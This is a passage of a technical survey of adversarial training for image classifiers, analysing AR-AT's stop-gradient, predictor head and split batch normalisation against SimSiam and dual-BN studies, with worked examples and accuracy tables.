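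With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, RAAT beats Cons-AT by 0.27 points in clean accuracy and 0.22 points under AutoAttack, differences about as large as the reported variation across three runs. Wang and colleagues' ablations find that the boundary rule and DICAR each help on their own. These experiments do not show whether DICAR works by straightening the network's response or by making clean and attacked predictions agree. Training with $\beta$ fixed at 1 would remove the blending and keep the agreement. Measuring the features at intermediate points along the attack would test Definition 1 directly.

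## Choosing which representation moves: the stop-gradient and the predictor head

The plain invariance penalty can bring a network's clean features $z$ and its attacked features $z'$ together by moving either one. Moving the clean features towards the attacked ones could do harm, because the classifier needs the clean features and the attacked features are a damaged copy of them. Waseda and colleagues designed AR-AT (Asymmetric Representation-regularized Adversarial Training) to avoid this. It keeps only the half of the penalty that moves the attacked features.

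### Splitting the penalty in two

The tool for this is the stop-gradient. The expression $\mathrm{sg}(z)$ has the same value as $z$, but the training software treats it as a constant when it computes gradients. By the chain rule, the gradient of the symmetric penalty is a sum of two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta D(z', z) = \nabla_\theta D\big(z', \mathrm{sg}(z)\big) + \nabla_\theta D\big(\mathrm{sg}(z'), z\big).$$

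The term $D(z', \mathrm{sg}(z))$ pulls the attacked features towards the current position of the clean ones. AR-AT removes the other term, $D(\mathrm{sg}(z'), z)$, which pulls the clean features towards the attacked ones.

The stop-gradient holds the target, the clean features $z$, constant only while a single gradient is computed. Because $z$ and $z'$ come from the same weights, an update that moves $z'$ usually moves $z$ as well.

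Waseda and colleagues cite gradient conflict as the reason for the removal. Two loss terms conflict when their gradients have a negative inner product, because a small gradient descent step on one then raises the other.

### A one-weight example

The smallest possible network has one weight $w$ and one feature $z = wx$, which is also its logit for the positive class. Let $w = 1$, the clean input be $x = 2$, the attacked input be $x' = 1$, and the true class be positive. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is $\log(1 + e^{-wx})$, and its derivative with respect to $w$ is $-x/(1 + e^{wx})$. The derivative is $-0.24$ for the clean input and $-0.27$ for the attacked one, or $-0.51$ in total. Training subtracts the gradient, so the classification loss increases $w$.

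Let the penalty be half the squared distance between the features. Then

$$\tfrac12 (z - z')^2 = \tfrac12 (2w - w)^2 = \tfrac12 w^2,$$

and its derivative is $w$, or $+1$. The penalty decreases $w$, so it conflicts with the classification loss. With the clean feature held at 2, the penalty becomes $\tfrac12(w - 2)^2$ and the derivative is $-1$. With the attacked feature held at 1, it becomes $\tfrac12(2w - 1)^2$ and the derivative is $+2$.

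| Loss term | Gradient at $w = 1$ | Effect on $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, both inputs | −0.51 | increase |
| Symmetric penalty | +1 | decrease |
| Attacked feature towards clean, $D(z', \mathrm{sg}(z))$ | −1 | increase |
| Clean feature towards attacked, $D(\mathrm{sg}(z'), z)$ | +2 | decrease |

All of the conflict comes from the term that moves the clean feature. Without it, the penalty and the classification loss agree.

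The drawback of this agreement is that, in this network, minimising the stop-gradient penalty widens the gap it is supposed to close. A step of size 0.1 raises $w$ from 1 to 1.1. This moves the attacked feature from 1 to 1.1, closer to its target of 2, but it also moves the clean feature from 2 to 2.2. The gap $z - z'$ equals $w$, so it too grows from 1 to 1.1. Recomputed at each step, the stop-gradient penalty has gradient $-w$, the opposite of the symmetric penalty's.

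The symmetric penalty fails in the other direction. When it is added to the classification loss with a weight of 1, $w$ settles at about 0.71. With a weight of 30, $w$ settles near 0.05, and the network assigns a probability of only 52% to the correct class of the clean input.

The gap does not always grow in a larger network. For a single linear feature $z = w \cdot x$ of many pixels, with perturbation $\delta = x' - x$, one step of size $\eta$ on the symmetric penalty multiplies the gap by $1 - \eta\|\delta\|^2$, which shrinks it if the step is small. The same step on the stop-gradient penalty multiplies the gap by $1 - \eta\, x' \cdot \delta$, which shrinks it only if $x' \cdot \delta$ is positive. In the one-weight example, $x' \cdot \delta = -1$ because the attack removes part of the input. If the perturbation were at right angles to the clean image, $x' \cdot \delta$ would equal $\|\delta\|^2$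 and the two penalties would close the gap equally fast.

Waseda and colleagues also analyse a linear layer. With weights $W$, its attacked features are $z' = z + W^\top\delta$. They argue that pulling $z'$ towards $z$ purifies the features by driving $W^\top\delta$ to zero, whereas pulling $z$ towards $z'$ contaminates the clean features with noise. The one-weight example contradicts this, because the term they keep moves $w\delta$ from $-1$ to $-1.1$, and the term they drop would have shrunk it. They treat $z'$ as if it could move separately from $z$, which a linear layer with shared weights does not always allow. A deep network can move the two more separately, since its nonlinear layers can respond differently to clean and attacked images.

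Measurements by Waseda and colleagues are consistent with the example. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the Euclidean distance between clean and attacked features grew during training under every method they tried, including standard training and ordinary adversarial training. It grew more with the stop-gradient than with the symmetric penalty. They conclude that the stop-gradient weakens the regularisation. But longer feature vectors could explain part of the growth, because the penalty in these experiments is a cosine distance, which does not limit vector length.

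### Collapse, and where the stop-gradient comes from

As $w$ approaches zero, every input gets the same feature, an outcome called collapse. Shrinking the features does not reduce a penalty based on cosine distance, but such a penalty still allows collapse. Adding 10 to every entry turns $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$ into $(13, 14)$ and $(14, 13)$, and the cosine distance falls from 0.04 to 0.003. A linear classifier can cancel the added constant through its biases, so the penalty can fall by more than 90% without changing the predictions.

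Collapse was first a problem in self-supervised learning, which trains image encoders without labels. Many self-supervised methods use Siamese networks, which pass two augmented copies of an image through the same encoder and are trained to make the outputs similar. Because the loss uses no labels, an encoder that gives every image the same output minimises it. Earlier methods prevented this in different ways. SimCLR pushes the features of different images apart, SwAV groups images into clusters of balanced size, and BYOL takes its targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

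Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, showed that a simpler design avoids collapse. Their method, SimSiam, passes the features of one copy through a small network called a predictor and applies a stop-gradient to the features of the other. With $q$ for the predictor and $z_1, z_2$ for the two sets of features, the loss is

$$\tfrac12 D\big(q(z_1), \mathrm{sg}(z_2)\big) + \tfrac12 D\big(q(z_2), \mathrm{sg}(z_1)\big).$$

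"Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning" trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs with the stop-gradient, and a linear classifier fitted to the frozen features reached 67.7% accuracy. Without the stop-gradient, the loss dropped to its minimum almost immediately, the outputs became constant, and accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes.

Removing the predictor instead also gave 0.1%, which follows from the decomposition of the symmetric penalty. Without $q$, the gradients of the two halves of the SimSiam loss add up to half the gradient of $D(z_1, z_2)$, so the stop-gradient only rescales the loss. A version with just one of the halves also failed without a predictor and worked with one, although this algebra does not apply to it. Keeping the predictor at its random initial weights gave 1.5%, but in that case the result was low because training did not converge.

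*How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) later tested other arrangements. SimSiam reached 66.62% in its experiments, while three variants collapsed to 1%. One had no predictor, and another had a predictor on both sides. The third reversed the roles, so that the encoder's output moved towards the predictor's output. This reversed variant resembles the term $D(\mathrm{sg}(z'), z)$ that AR-AT drops, because in both, the side meant to be the reference moves.

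Chen and He suggest that SimSiam implicitly alternates between two problems, as k-means clustering does. One step improves the encoder while holding each image's target fixed, and the next recomputes the targets. The ideal target would be an image's average feature over all augmentations, and they propose that the predictor learns to estimate this average. As evidence, they replaced the predictor with a running average of each image's past features and still reached 55.0%. They acknowledge that the hypothesis does not explain why SimSiam avoids collapse, which remains an empirical observation.

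Unlike SimSiam, adversarial training uses labels. Constant features would give a cross-entropy of at least $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ on a balanced ten-class dataset, so the classification terms discourage complete collapse. Waseda and colleagues' network with the plain symmetric penalty still classified 82.93% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Removing the stop-gradient makes SimSiam's features collapse, but in adversarial training it changes accuracy by a few points at most.

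Partial collapse remains possible, and there is some evidence for it. The average cosine similarity between clean and attacked features was 0.9985 with the plain penalty and 0.9423 with ordinary adversarial training. In a two-dimensional map of the clean features of 2,000 test images, the classes were also less separated with the plain penalty than with AR-AT. The complete AR-AT network had a similarity of 0.9450, hardly more than ordinary adversarial training, but its clean and robust accuracy were both higher. Greater invariance by this measure is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for AR-AT's advantage.

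Adversarial training also has a natural reference, the clean image, so it makes sense to apply the stop-gradient only to its representation and move the attacked image's representation towards it. SimSiam's two augmented copies are interchangeable, and Chen and He average the loss over both directions because this improves accuracy.

### How much conflict there is

Waseda and colleagues compared the gradient of the penalty with the gradient of the combined clean and adversarial classification loss while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With the plain penalty, the two gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.06 and conflicted for more than 40% of the parameters. When they measured the two halves of the penalty separately, only $D(\mathrm{sg}(z'), z)$ conflicted strongly with classification. Using just the other half, $D(z', \mathrm{sg}(z))$, raised the average similarity to 0.68.

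"Conflict" overstates the effect of the plain penalty as a whole. With a similarity of 0.06, the two gradients are almost at right angles, and even unrelated gradients would have opposite signs for about half of the parameters. The near-zero average is better understood as the sum of a helpful pull and a harmful one. It does not seem to be an artefact of small batches, since the share of parameters with opposite signs stayed around 50% across batch sizes and appeared to rise with larger ones.

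High similarity is not necessarily good either. When a single linear feature is also the logit, the stop-gradient penalty agrees with the classification loss whenever the attack lowers the true class's logit and $x \cdot x'$ is positive. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, $x \cdot x'$ is positive except in trivial cases such as an all-black image, so agreement is almost automatic. If the similarity reached 1, adding the penalty would only increase the step size in the direction already set by the classification loss.

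Removing the conflict did not reliably improve the networks. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding only the stop-gradient lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.50% to 45.21%. This 1.29-point drop exceeds the usual variation between runs, judging by the standard deviation of 0.47 points that Waseda and colleagues report for five runs of the complete method. The stop-gradient alone improved the trade-off in only two of the four combinations of architecture and dataset: WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Their explanation is that the wider feature gap makes it harder for clean and attacked images to share batch-normalisation layers.

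The stop-gradient had a larger effect when clean and attacked images had separate normalisation layers. Waseda and colleagues also tested the stop-gradient on predictions instead of features, using a modified version of TRADES. This version applies a stop-gradient to the clean prediction, swaps the arguments of the KL divergence and adds a classification loss on attacked images.

| Method (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
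|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 81.25% | 48.54% |
| Modified TRADES, complete | 85.62% | 48.58% |
| Modified TRADES without the stop-gradient | 82.13% | 48.97% |
| Modified TRADES without separate normalisation | 80.90% | 49.93% |

With separate normalisation in place, the stop-gradient raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points. This is consistent with the idea that the symmetric penalty mainly harms the network's processing of clean inputs, but it doesn't support the idea that resolving the conflict makes a network more robust.

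### Changing the gradients instead of the loss

Another way to deal with conflict is to keep both loss terms and alter their gradients before each update. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a different pair of gradients, $g_c$ from the classification loss on clean images and $g_a$ from the classification loss on attacked images. Conflict between these two can arise without any invariance penalty.

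Their rule depends on the cosine similarity $\phi$ between $g_c$ and $g_a$ and on a threshold $\tau$, typically 0.8 or 0.9. If $\phi$ exceeds $\tau$, the update uses $g_c$ alone. Otherwise it uses

$$g_* = g_a + \frac{\|g_a\|\big(\tau\sqrt{1-\phi^2} - \phi\sqrt{1-\tau^2}\big)}{\|g_c\|\sqrt{1-\tau^2}}\; g_c,$$

which adds just enough of the clean gradient to bring the cosine similarity between $g_*$ and $g_c$ up to $\tau$. For example, let $g_c = (1, 0)$, $g_a = (-0.6, 0.8)$ and $\tau = 0.8$. Then $\phi = -0.6$, the multiplier is 1.67 and $g_* = (1.07, 0.8)$, whose cosine similarity with $g_c$ is 0.8 as intended.

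The rule strongly favours clean accuracy, which Xue and colleagues say should have priority. In the example, $g_*$ is at right angles to $g_a$, so a small step has almost no effect on the adversarial loss. If $\phi$ were below $-0.6$, the step would increase the adversarial loss. The plain average of the two gradients, $(0.2, 0.4)$, has a positive inner product with both, so a small step using it would lower both losses.

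Xue and colleagues motivate the rule with the extreme case $g_a = -g_c$, in which averaging gives a zero update and training stalls. Their formula also gives zero in this case, because with $\phi = -1$ and gradients of equal length, the multiplier is 1 and $g_* = g_a + g_c = 0$.

They also argue that conflict becomes more severe as the perturbation budget grows. Their measure is $\mu = \|g_c\|\,\|g_a\|\,(1 - \phi)$. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the adversarial gradient is approximately $g_c + H\delta$, where the matrix $H$ describes how the clean gradient changes with the input. Substituting this gives

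$$\mu = \tfrac12\Big(\|H\delta\|^2 - \big(\|g_c\| - \|g_a\|\big)^2\Big) \le \tfrac12 \lambda_{\max} \|\delta\|^2,$$

with $\lambda_{\max}$ the largest eigenvalue of $H^\top H$. The bound grows with the square of the budget, but a growing upper bound does not prove that $\mu$ itself grows. An experiment provides more direct evidence. Xue and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell the digits 1 and 2 apart, a case in which an exact formula gives the worst attack, and $\mu$ rose almost quadratically as the budget went from 0.05 to 0.3. Even so, $\mu$ is positive whenever the gradients are not perfectly aligned, so a large value does not require a negative inner product.

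With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, $\tau = 0.8$ gave 86.59% clean accuracy and 74.42% accuracy under PGD, compared with 82.39% and 47.03% for equal weighting of the two losses. However, accuracy under PGD was still 70.33% at a budget of 32/255, four times the training budget, which suggests that the attack was failing. The 2024 preprint by Xue and colleagues reports 35.17% under AutoAttack at the standard budget. That is lower than the 42.42% that Waseda and colleagues measured for ordinary adversarial training with the same architecture, though the training set-ups differ. Raising $\tau$ to 0.9 increased clean accuracy to 90.09% and reduced AutoAttack accuracy to 24.72%, so raising the threshold appears to trade robustness for clean accuracy.

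To check for gradient masking, Xue and colleagues ran Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Their method kept 73.44% accuracy and equal weighting kept 68.08%. But a network with standard training kept 70.3% in the same test, so the attack was too weak to rule out gradient masking.

### The predictor head

AR-AT uses SimSiam's predictor as well as its stop-gradient. The penalty becomes $D(q(z'), \mathrm{sg}(z))$, where the predictor $q$ has two linear layers, with a hidden width one quarter of the feature width. For the 512 features at the end of a ResNet-18, the widths are 512, 128 and 512. The predictor adds about 131,000 weights, roughly 1% of the network, and is only needed during training.

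With a predictor, the attacked features only have to contain enough information to predict the clean ones, rather than match them. In the one-weight example, the predictor $q(z') = 2z'$ maps the attacked feature $z' = 1$ to the clean value $z = 2$, so the penalty is zero even though the gap between $z$ and $z'$ has not changed. At test time the classifier receives $z'$ without this correction, so a predictor could learn to undo the attack and leave the network no more robust than before.

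A looser constraint can still be useful, because an attack may destroy information that no network could recover. Suppose clean features of 2 and 3 both become 1 under attack, equally often. Without a predictor, the penalty would pull the attacked feature towards 2 on some images and towards 3 on others. With squared error, the best predictor outputs 2.5 in both cases, and the pulls on the attacked feature tend to cancel out. Chen and He propose a similar role for the predictor in SimSiam, with augmentations in place of attacks.

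Waseda and colleagues attribute the benefit to more stable training. They found that with the predictor, the attacked features changed less from one epoch to the next, as measured by cosine distance, and the norm of the loss gradient was smaller. A weaker penalty might have the same effects, so these measurements do not show that the predictor does anything that a lower $\gamma$ would not.

The predictor mostly improves accuracy on clean images. In a ResNet-18 that already had the stop-gradient and separate normalisation, adding the predictor raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.51% to 87.23% and left AutoAttack accuracy unchanged at 49.30%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 67.04% to 67.64% and AutoAttack accuracy from 22.25% to 22.42%.

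### All eight combinations

Waseda and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with every combination of the stop-gradient, the predictor and split batch normalisation, which gives clean and attacked images separate normalisation layers. They applied the penalty to the penultimate layer and measured robust accuracy with PGD-20, a weaker test than AutoAttack.

| Stop-gradient | Predictor | Split batch normalisation | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | Gradient similarity |
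|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 82.93% | 48.89% | 0.06 |
| yes | no | no | 82.47% | 48.57% | 0.68 |
| no | yes | no | 83.49% | 48.22% | 0.00 |
| yes | yes | no | 83.00% | 49.14% | 0.63 |
| no | no | yes | 84.35% | 51.34% | 0.14 |
| yes | no | yes | 85.51% | 51.46% | 0.59 |
| no | yes | yes | 84.07% | 50.79% | 0.00 |
| yes | yes | yes | 86.29% | 52.40% | 0.52 |

The paper reports a clean accuracy of 86.29% with all three components but 87.23% in the separate test of the predictor, and does not explain the difference. The two experiments appear to use the same configuration, since both give 85.51% without the predictor. A third experiment in the paper, which varied the layers that the penalty acts on, favours the lower figure: it gave 86.28% with the penultimate layer alone. The predictor's gain in clean accuracy could be 0.8 points instead of 1.7.

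The predictor improved robustness only when combined with a stop-gradient. Adding it raised PGD-20 accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 points with a stop-gradient but lowered it by 0.6 to 0.7 points without one. These differences are small and could be due to chance, as the table doesn't report variation between runs, but their direction is the same with and without split batch normalisation. The pattern also fits SimSiam's finding that a predictor alone does not prevent collapse.

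The benefit of the stop-gradient depends on split batch normalisation. With shared normalisation layers, the stop-gradient lowered clean accuracy by about half a point, with or without the predictor. With split layers, it raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points without the predictor and 2.2 points with it. Compared with the plain penalty, combining the stop-gradient and the predictor with shared layers raised clean accuracy by only 0.1 points and accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.3 points.

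Gradient similarity predicts these results poorly. The network with the highest similarity, 0.68, had the lowest clean accuracy of the eight. Using only split batch normalisation left the similarity at 0.14, but gave accuracy 1.9 points higher than that network's on clean images and 2.8 points higher under PGD-20. Split batch normalisation was also the only component that improved both clean and PGD-20 accuracy in every comparison, adding between 2.5 and 3.3 points under PGD-20.

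## Normalising clean and adversarial inputs

Split batch normalisation gave the most consistent gains of AR-AT's three components. It uses separate means and variances for clean and attacked images, as well as separate learned scales and shifts. The usual explanation for the gains is that a shared mean and variance are unsuitable for normalising both kinds of image, but later experiments suggest that the separate scales and shifts matter at least as much.

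### What a shared layer does to a mixed batch

Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of clean and attacked images. In one channel, the clean activations have mean 0, the attacked ones have mean 1, and both have variance 1. The whole batch then has mean 0.5 and variance 1.25. Of that variance, 1 comes from the spread within each group and $0.5^2 = 0.25$ from the distance between each group's mean and the batch mean.

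A shared layer subtracts 0.5 and divides by $\sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.12$. The clean group then has a mean of −0.45 and the attacked group a mean of +0.45, each with a standard deviation of 0.89. Separate layers would give both groups a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The learned scale and shift can correct this for only one group at a time. With a scale of 1.12, the clean group needs a shift of 0.5 to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the attacked group needs a shift of −0.5. This is called the mixture distribution problem. It is not obviously harmful, because the shared layer applies the same linear map to every image and later layers can adapt to the remaining difference.

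A similar problem arises when the training code passes clean and adversarial inputs through the network separately. Each group is normalised with its own statistics during training, but both update the same running averages, which settle near a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1. At test time, the clean activations therefore have mean −0.5 after normalisation, although they had mean 0 in training. Splitting the layer also removes this mismatch.

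### The two-domain hypothesis

*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) introduced split normalisation to adversarial training through experiments on the full ImageNet dataset. Xie and Yuille trained a 152-layer residual network with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Their attack picked a random wrong class for each image and perturbed the image towards that class, taking 30 steps in training and 2,000 in testing.

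Training on both clean and attacked images gave 20.9% robust accuracy, and leaving out the clean images raised this to 39.2%. Xie and Yuille proposed that clean and attacked images come from two different domains, so a single set of statistics describes neither well. They cited evidence that attacked images produce noisier feature maps and that classifiers can learn to tell the two apart.

They tested the idea with split batch normalisation and, separately, with group normalisation. Group normalisation divides each image's channels into groups and computes a mean and variance within each group, so no other image affects the result.

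| Training images | Normalisation | Clean accuracy | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | Batch | 78.9% | – |
| Attacked only | Batch | 62.3% | 39.2% |
| Both | Batch, shared | – | 20.9% |
| Both | Batch, split; layers for attacked images | 64.4% | 38.3% |
| Both | Batch, split; layers for clean images | 79.3% | – |
| Both | Group, shared | 67.5% | 39.0% |

Both remedies restored the robustness lost because of the clean images. Group normalisation did slightly better than the split on both measures, and it does not require choosing between two sets of layers at test time.

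Xie and Yuille also retrained only the normalisation layers of a finished network. When the network had been trained on attacked images, retraining these layers on clean images for a few epochs raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. Retraining them on attacked images in a network trained on clean ones left robust accuracy at 0%. The convolutional filters therefore have to learn from attacked images, and the normalisation layers can then adapt the filters to clean images.

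At the end of adversarial training, the batch variance used in training still differed in some channels from the running average used in testing. Switching to the running averages for the last ten epochs of training raised robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2% when training on attacked images only, and from 38.3% to 39.9% with split layers.

Xie and Yuille note that the problem does not always arise. In their tests with a perturbation budget of 8/255, a normalisation layer shared by clean and adversarial inputs was robust enough, and earlier work had found the same on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. These findings suggest that AR-AT should hardly need separate normalisation layers, because Waseda and colleagues tested it on small datasets with a budget of 8/255.

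### The split in AR-AT

The split helped AR-AT in every comparison. Waseda and colleagues trained two architectures on two datasets, with and without the stop-gradient, and applied the penalty to the last layer's features. Each cell gives the accuracy with shared layers, then with split layers.

| Dataset and network | Stop-gradient | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | no | 82.93% → 84.35% | 46.50% → 47.96% |
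| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | yes | 82.47% → 85.51% | 45.21% → 49.30% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | no | 86.25% → 87.13% | 41.17% → 47.31% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | yes | 86.60% → 88.27% | 42.04% → 47.98% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | no | 60.23% → 62.41% | 19.66% → 22.45% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | yes | 61.55% → 67.04% | 20.15% → 22.25% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | no | 61.70% → 62.72% | 20.72% → 24.32% |
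| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | yes | 61.82% → 67.87% | 19.76% → 24.46% |

The split does better in all sixteen comparisons, by 0.9 to 6.1 points in clean accuracy and by 1.5 to 6.1 points under AutoAttack. The smallest difference could be due to chance, but a consistent pattern across four combinations of dataset and network is unlikely to be. A ResNet-18 normalises about 4,800 channels, so a second set of scales and shifts adds about 9,600 parameters, less than 0.1% of the network.

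The evidence that mixed statistics cause the problem is weaker. Waseda and colleagues cite the growing distance between an image's clean and attacked features, but this distance does not determine the batch statistics. If two clean activations of −1 and 1 become 1 and −1 under attack, each moves by 2, but the mean stays at 0 and the variance at 1.

They also find that the running means vary less with split layers, especially in the layers for clean images. This evidence bears more directly on the claimed cause. However, the split also changes the learned scales and shifts, which affect the activations that later layers receive. The steadier means could therefore be a result of better training rather than its cause.

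### Which layers to keep

A network with split layers has one set for clean images and another for attacked images, but at test time it is not known which kind an image is. AR-AT therefore uses the layers trained on attacked images for every test image. It uses the layers for clean images only during training, to compute the clean classification loss and the target features for the penalty.

With the normalisation layers for attacked images, the complete AR-AT network (a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10) had 87.93% clean accuracy and 52.13% accuracy under PGD-20. With the normalisation layers for clean images, it had 92.84% and 1.98%, respectively. Both tests used the same convolutional filters. AR-AT's penalty therefore takes its targets from the clean-image mode, which is accurate on clean images but has almost no robustness.

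Waseda and colleagues describe their arrangement as more practical than earlier split networks, which they say need an oracle to choose the mode for best results. A user of those networks could also keep the layers for attacked images permanently, but AR-AT loses less clean accuracy when used this way. Its clean accuracy differs by 4.9 points between the two modes, compared with 12.1 points for a ResNet-18 that other researchers trained on CIFAR-10 with split layers but no invariance penalty. The penalty probably explains much of the difference, since it pulls the attacked mode's features towards those of the clean mode, though the training settings also differ.

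One can also mix the modes by averaging their normalisation parameters. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, found that such averages trade clean accuracy for robustness smoothly, whereas averaging the weights of two independently trained networks destroys both. Mixing therefore gives a user some control over the trade-off without retraining, but does not by itself produce a network that is best at both.

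### Statistics, or scale and shift?

Xie and Yuille's explanation involves only a layer's statistics, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, but their split also duplicates the learned scale $a$ and shift $b$. Rebuffi and colleagues tested the effects of the two separately on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy with shared statistics but separate scales and shifts matched that of a full split, above 34%, but fell almost to zero when everything was shared.

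In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also tested the opposite case, with separate statistics but a shared scale and shift. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with equally weighted classification losses on clean and attacked images and no invariance penalty. The table gives results for an attack budget of 8/255, except in the last column, which gives AutoAttack results for 16/255.

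| Separate parts | Mode at test time | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% | 0.48% |
| Both | attacked | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% | 23.14% |
| Both | clean | 94.91% | 0.32% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Scale and shift | attacked | 81.86% | 50.99% | 44.63% | 23.43% |
| Scale and shift | clean | 94.74% | 0.10% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
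| Statistics | attacked | 85.49% | 49.39% | 42.96% | 10.64% |
| Statistics | clean | 89.22% | 49.48% | 42.95% | 0.00% |

The first row shows that a shared layer can fail on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one of Xie and Yuille's exceptions. The shared layer looks almost as robust as the split under PGD-10, and the failure appears only under AutoAttack. The exceptions may therefore be due to the attacks researchers used at the time.

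At 8/255, separating only the statistics, or only the scales and shifts, recovers more than 90% of the gain from the full split. At 16/255, separate scales and shifts recover all of it, while separate statistics recover less than half. The claim that the statistics are the essential part is therefore wrong, but they still matter considerably at the standard budget. With separate statistics and the clean mode, the network reached 89.22% clean accuracy and 42.95% under AutoAttack. Many users would prefer it to the full split in its attacked mode, which is 6.5 points less accurate on clean inputs and 3.2 points more robust.

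Some algebra explains why separate scales and shifts are enough. At test time $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are fixed, so (leaving out the tiny constant $\kappa$) the layer computes

$$v = \frac{a}{\sigma}\,u + \left(b - \frac{a\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

a straight line in the activation $u$. With two sets of $a$ and $b$, the layer can produce any two lines, including the pair that a full split would produce. With a shared $a$ and $b$, the two lines differ only as far as the statistics do. If the statistics are similar, the two modes are nearly the same function, which fits the almost identical AutoAttack results for the two modes at 8/255.

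Separate statistics raised AutoAttack accuracy from 7.03% to about 43%, but the algebra does not explain why, since they give the network little additional freedom. One untested possibility is that a network with fully shared layers learns to recognise the images that its training attack produces and treats them as a special case. It would then resist PGD-10, which resembles the training attack, but fail against AutoAttack. Separate statistics remove the average difference between clean and adversarial images, which would make the training attack's images harder to recognise.

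Another experiment is evidence against the idea that clean and attacked images need separate statistics. Zhang and colleagues swapped the normalisation layers during training, so that attacked images used the clean statistics and clean images used the adversarial ones. At a perturbation size of 16/255, AutoAttack accuracy was 22.40%, against 22.51% with the usual arrangement. Training only on attacked images but normalising them with clean statistics also gave about the same robustness under PGD-10 as ordinary adversarial training.

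### How far apart the two domains are

The best-known evidence that clean and attacked images form two domains is a plot by Xie and Yuille, in which the running means and variances of 20 channels in their ResNet-152 differ clearly between the two groups. Zhang and colleagues found a flaw in this comparison. Before reaching a given layer, the two groups have already passed through earlier layers that scale and shift their activations differently. If an earlier layer has a shift of 0 in the clean mode and 1 in the attacked mode, the next layer will generally record different means for the two modes even when the same images pass through both.

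To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues passed clean and attacked images through the same scales and shifts and recomputed the statistics. In the early layer they plotted, most of the difference between clean and attacked statistics disappeared. Passing the same images through different scales and shifts reproduced it. They then measured the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that one distribution's values must move to match another's. With the scales and shifts for attacked images, the distance between clean and attacked statistics was close to zero in every layer. The two sets of scales and shifts differed throughout the network.

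A small gap is most likely in that mode, because training makes it respond to attacked images as it would to clean ones. A network trained only on clean images is therefore an important comparison. In such a network, an attack with a budget of 16/255 changed the channel means and variances about as much as random noise of the same size. The noise lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6%, while the attack lowered it to zero. A shift in these statistics therefore explains little of an attack's effect on a network.

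The two-domain account is still in use. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) supports it with a plot of two separately trained networks, one for clean images and one for attacked images. The flaw is more serious in this comparison because the networks differ in all their weights, not only in their scales and shifts. *DisCoPatch* (2025), a paper on detecting inputs unlike the training data, attributes batch normalisation's poor performance in adversarial settings to the distinct distributions of clean and adversarial samples.

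Swapping parts of a trained network gives similar results. When Zhang and colleagues kept the scales and shifts for attacked images but recomputed the statistics from clean images, AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 was 46.55%, slightly above the original 46.19%. Copying the statistics from the clean mode reduced it to 9.16%, because those statistics came from activations produced with different scales and shifts. With the scales and shifts for clean images, robustness was zero or close to zero whichever statistics they used. When changing modes in a trained network, it is therefore better to recompute the statistics than to copy them.

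### The two-task hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues propose that the conflict is between two tasks, classifying clean images accurately and resisting attacks, rather than between two domains. A network that shares all its weights has to compromise between the tasks, and giving it some separate parameters lets it handle each one differently. In this view, the separate parameters need not be in the normalisation layers.

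They tested this by sharing all the batch-normalisation layers and giving the network two final linear classifiers. They also kept everything shared and added a KL penalty on the difference between clean and attacked predictions, much as TRADES does. All results are for a budget of 16/255. (The figure for the full split differs slightly from the one in the earlier table, as it does in the paper.)

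| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | 93.70% | 29.86% | 0.48% |
| Split normalisation, attacked mode | 61.84% | 31.67% | 22.51% |
| Two classifiers, attacked mode | 60.72% | 28.84% | 16.50% |
| Two classifiers, clean mode | 91.43% | 2.21% | 1.30% |
| Everything shared, with KL penalty | 68.86% | 33.61% | 23.60% |

Two classifiers recovered most of the robustness, even though the network still used one set of mixed statistics to compute features for clean and adversarial images. The KL penalty did better than the split on every measure. Unlike separate parameters, it makes the network solve both tasks in the same way. A network with mixed statistics can therefore be robust at this budget.

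Rebuffi and colleagues found that an even smaller change was enough to give a network both an accurate mode and a robust mode. In a vision transformer with 86 million parameters and no batch normalisation, they needed only separate copies of one input vector of 768 numbers.

Normalisation layers without batch statistics are a further test. If mixed statistics were the whole problem, these layers should be robust when fully shared. If the tasks were the whole problem, they should fail as badly as batch normalisation does. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNets with three such layers at 16/255:

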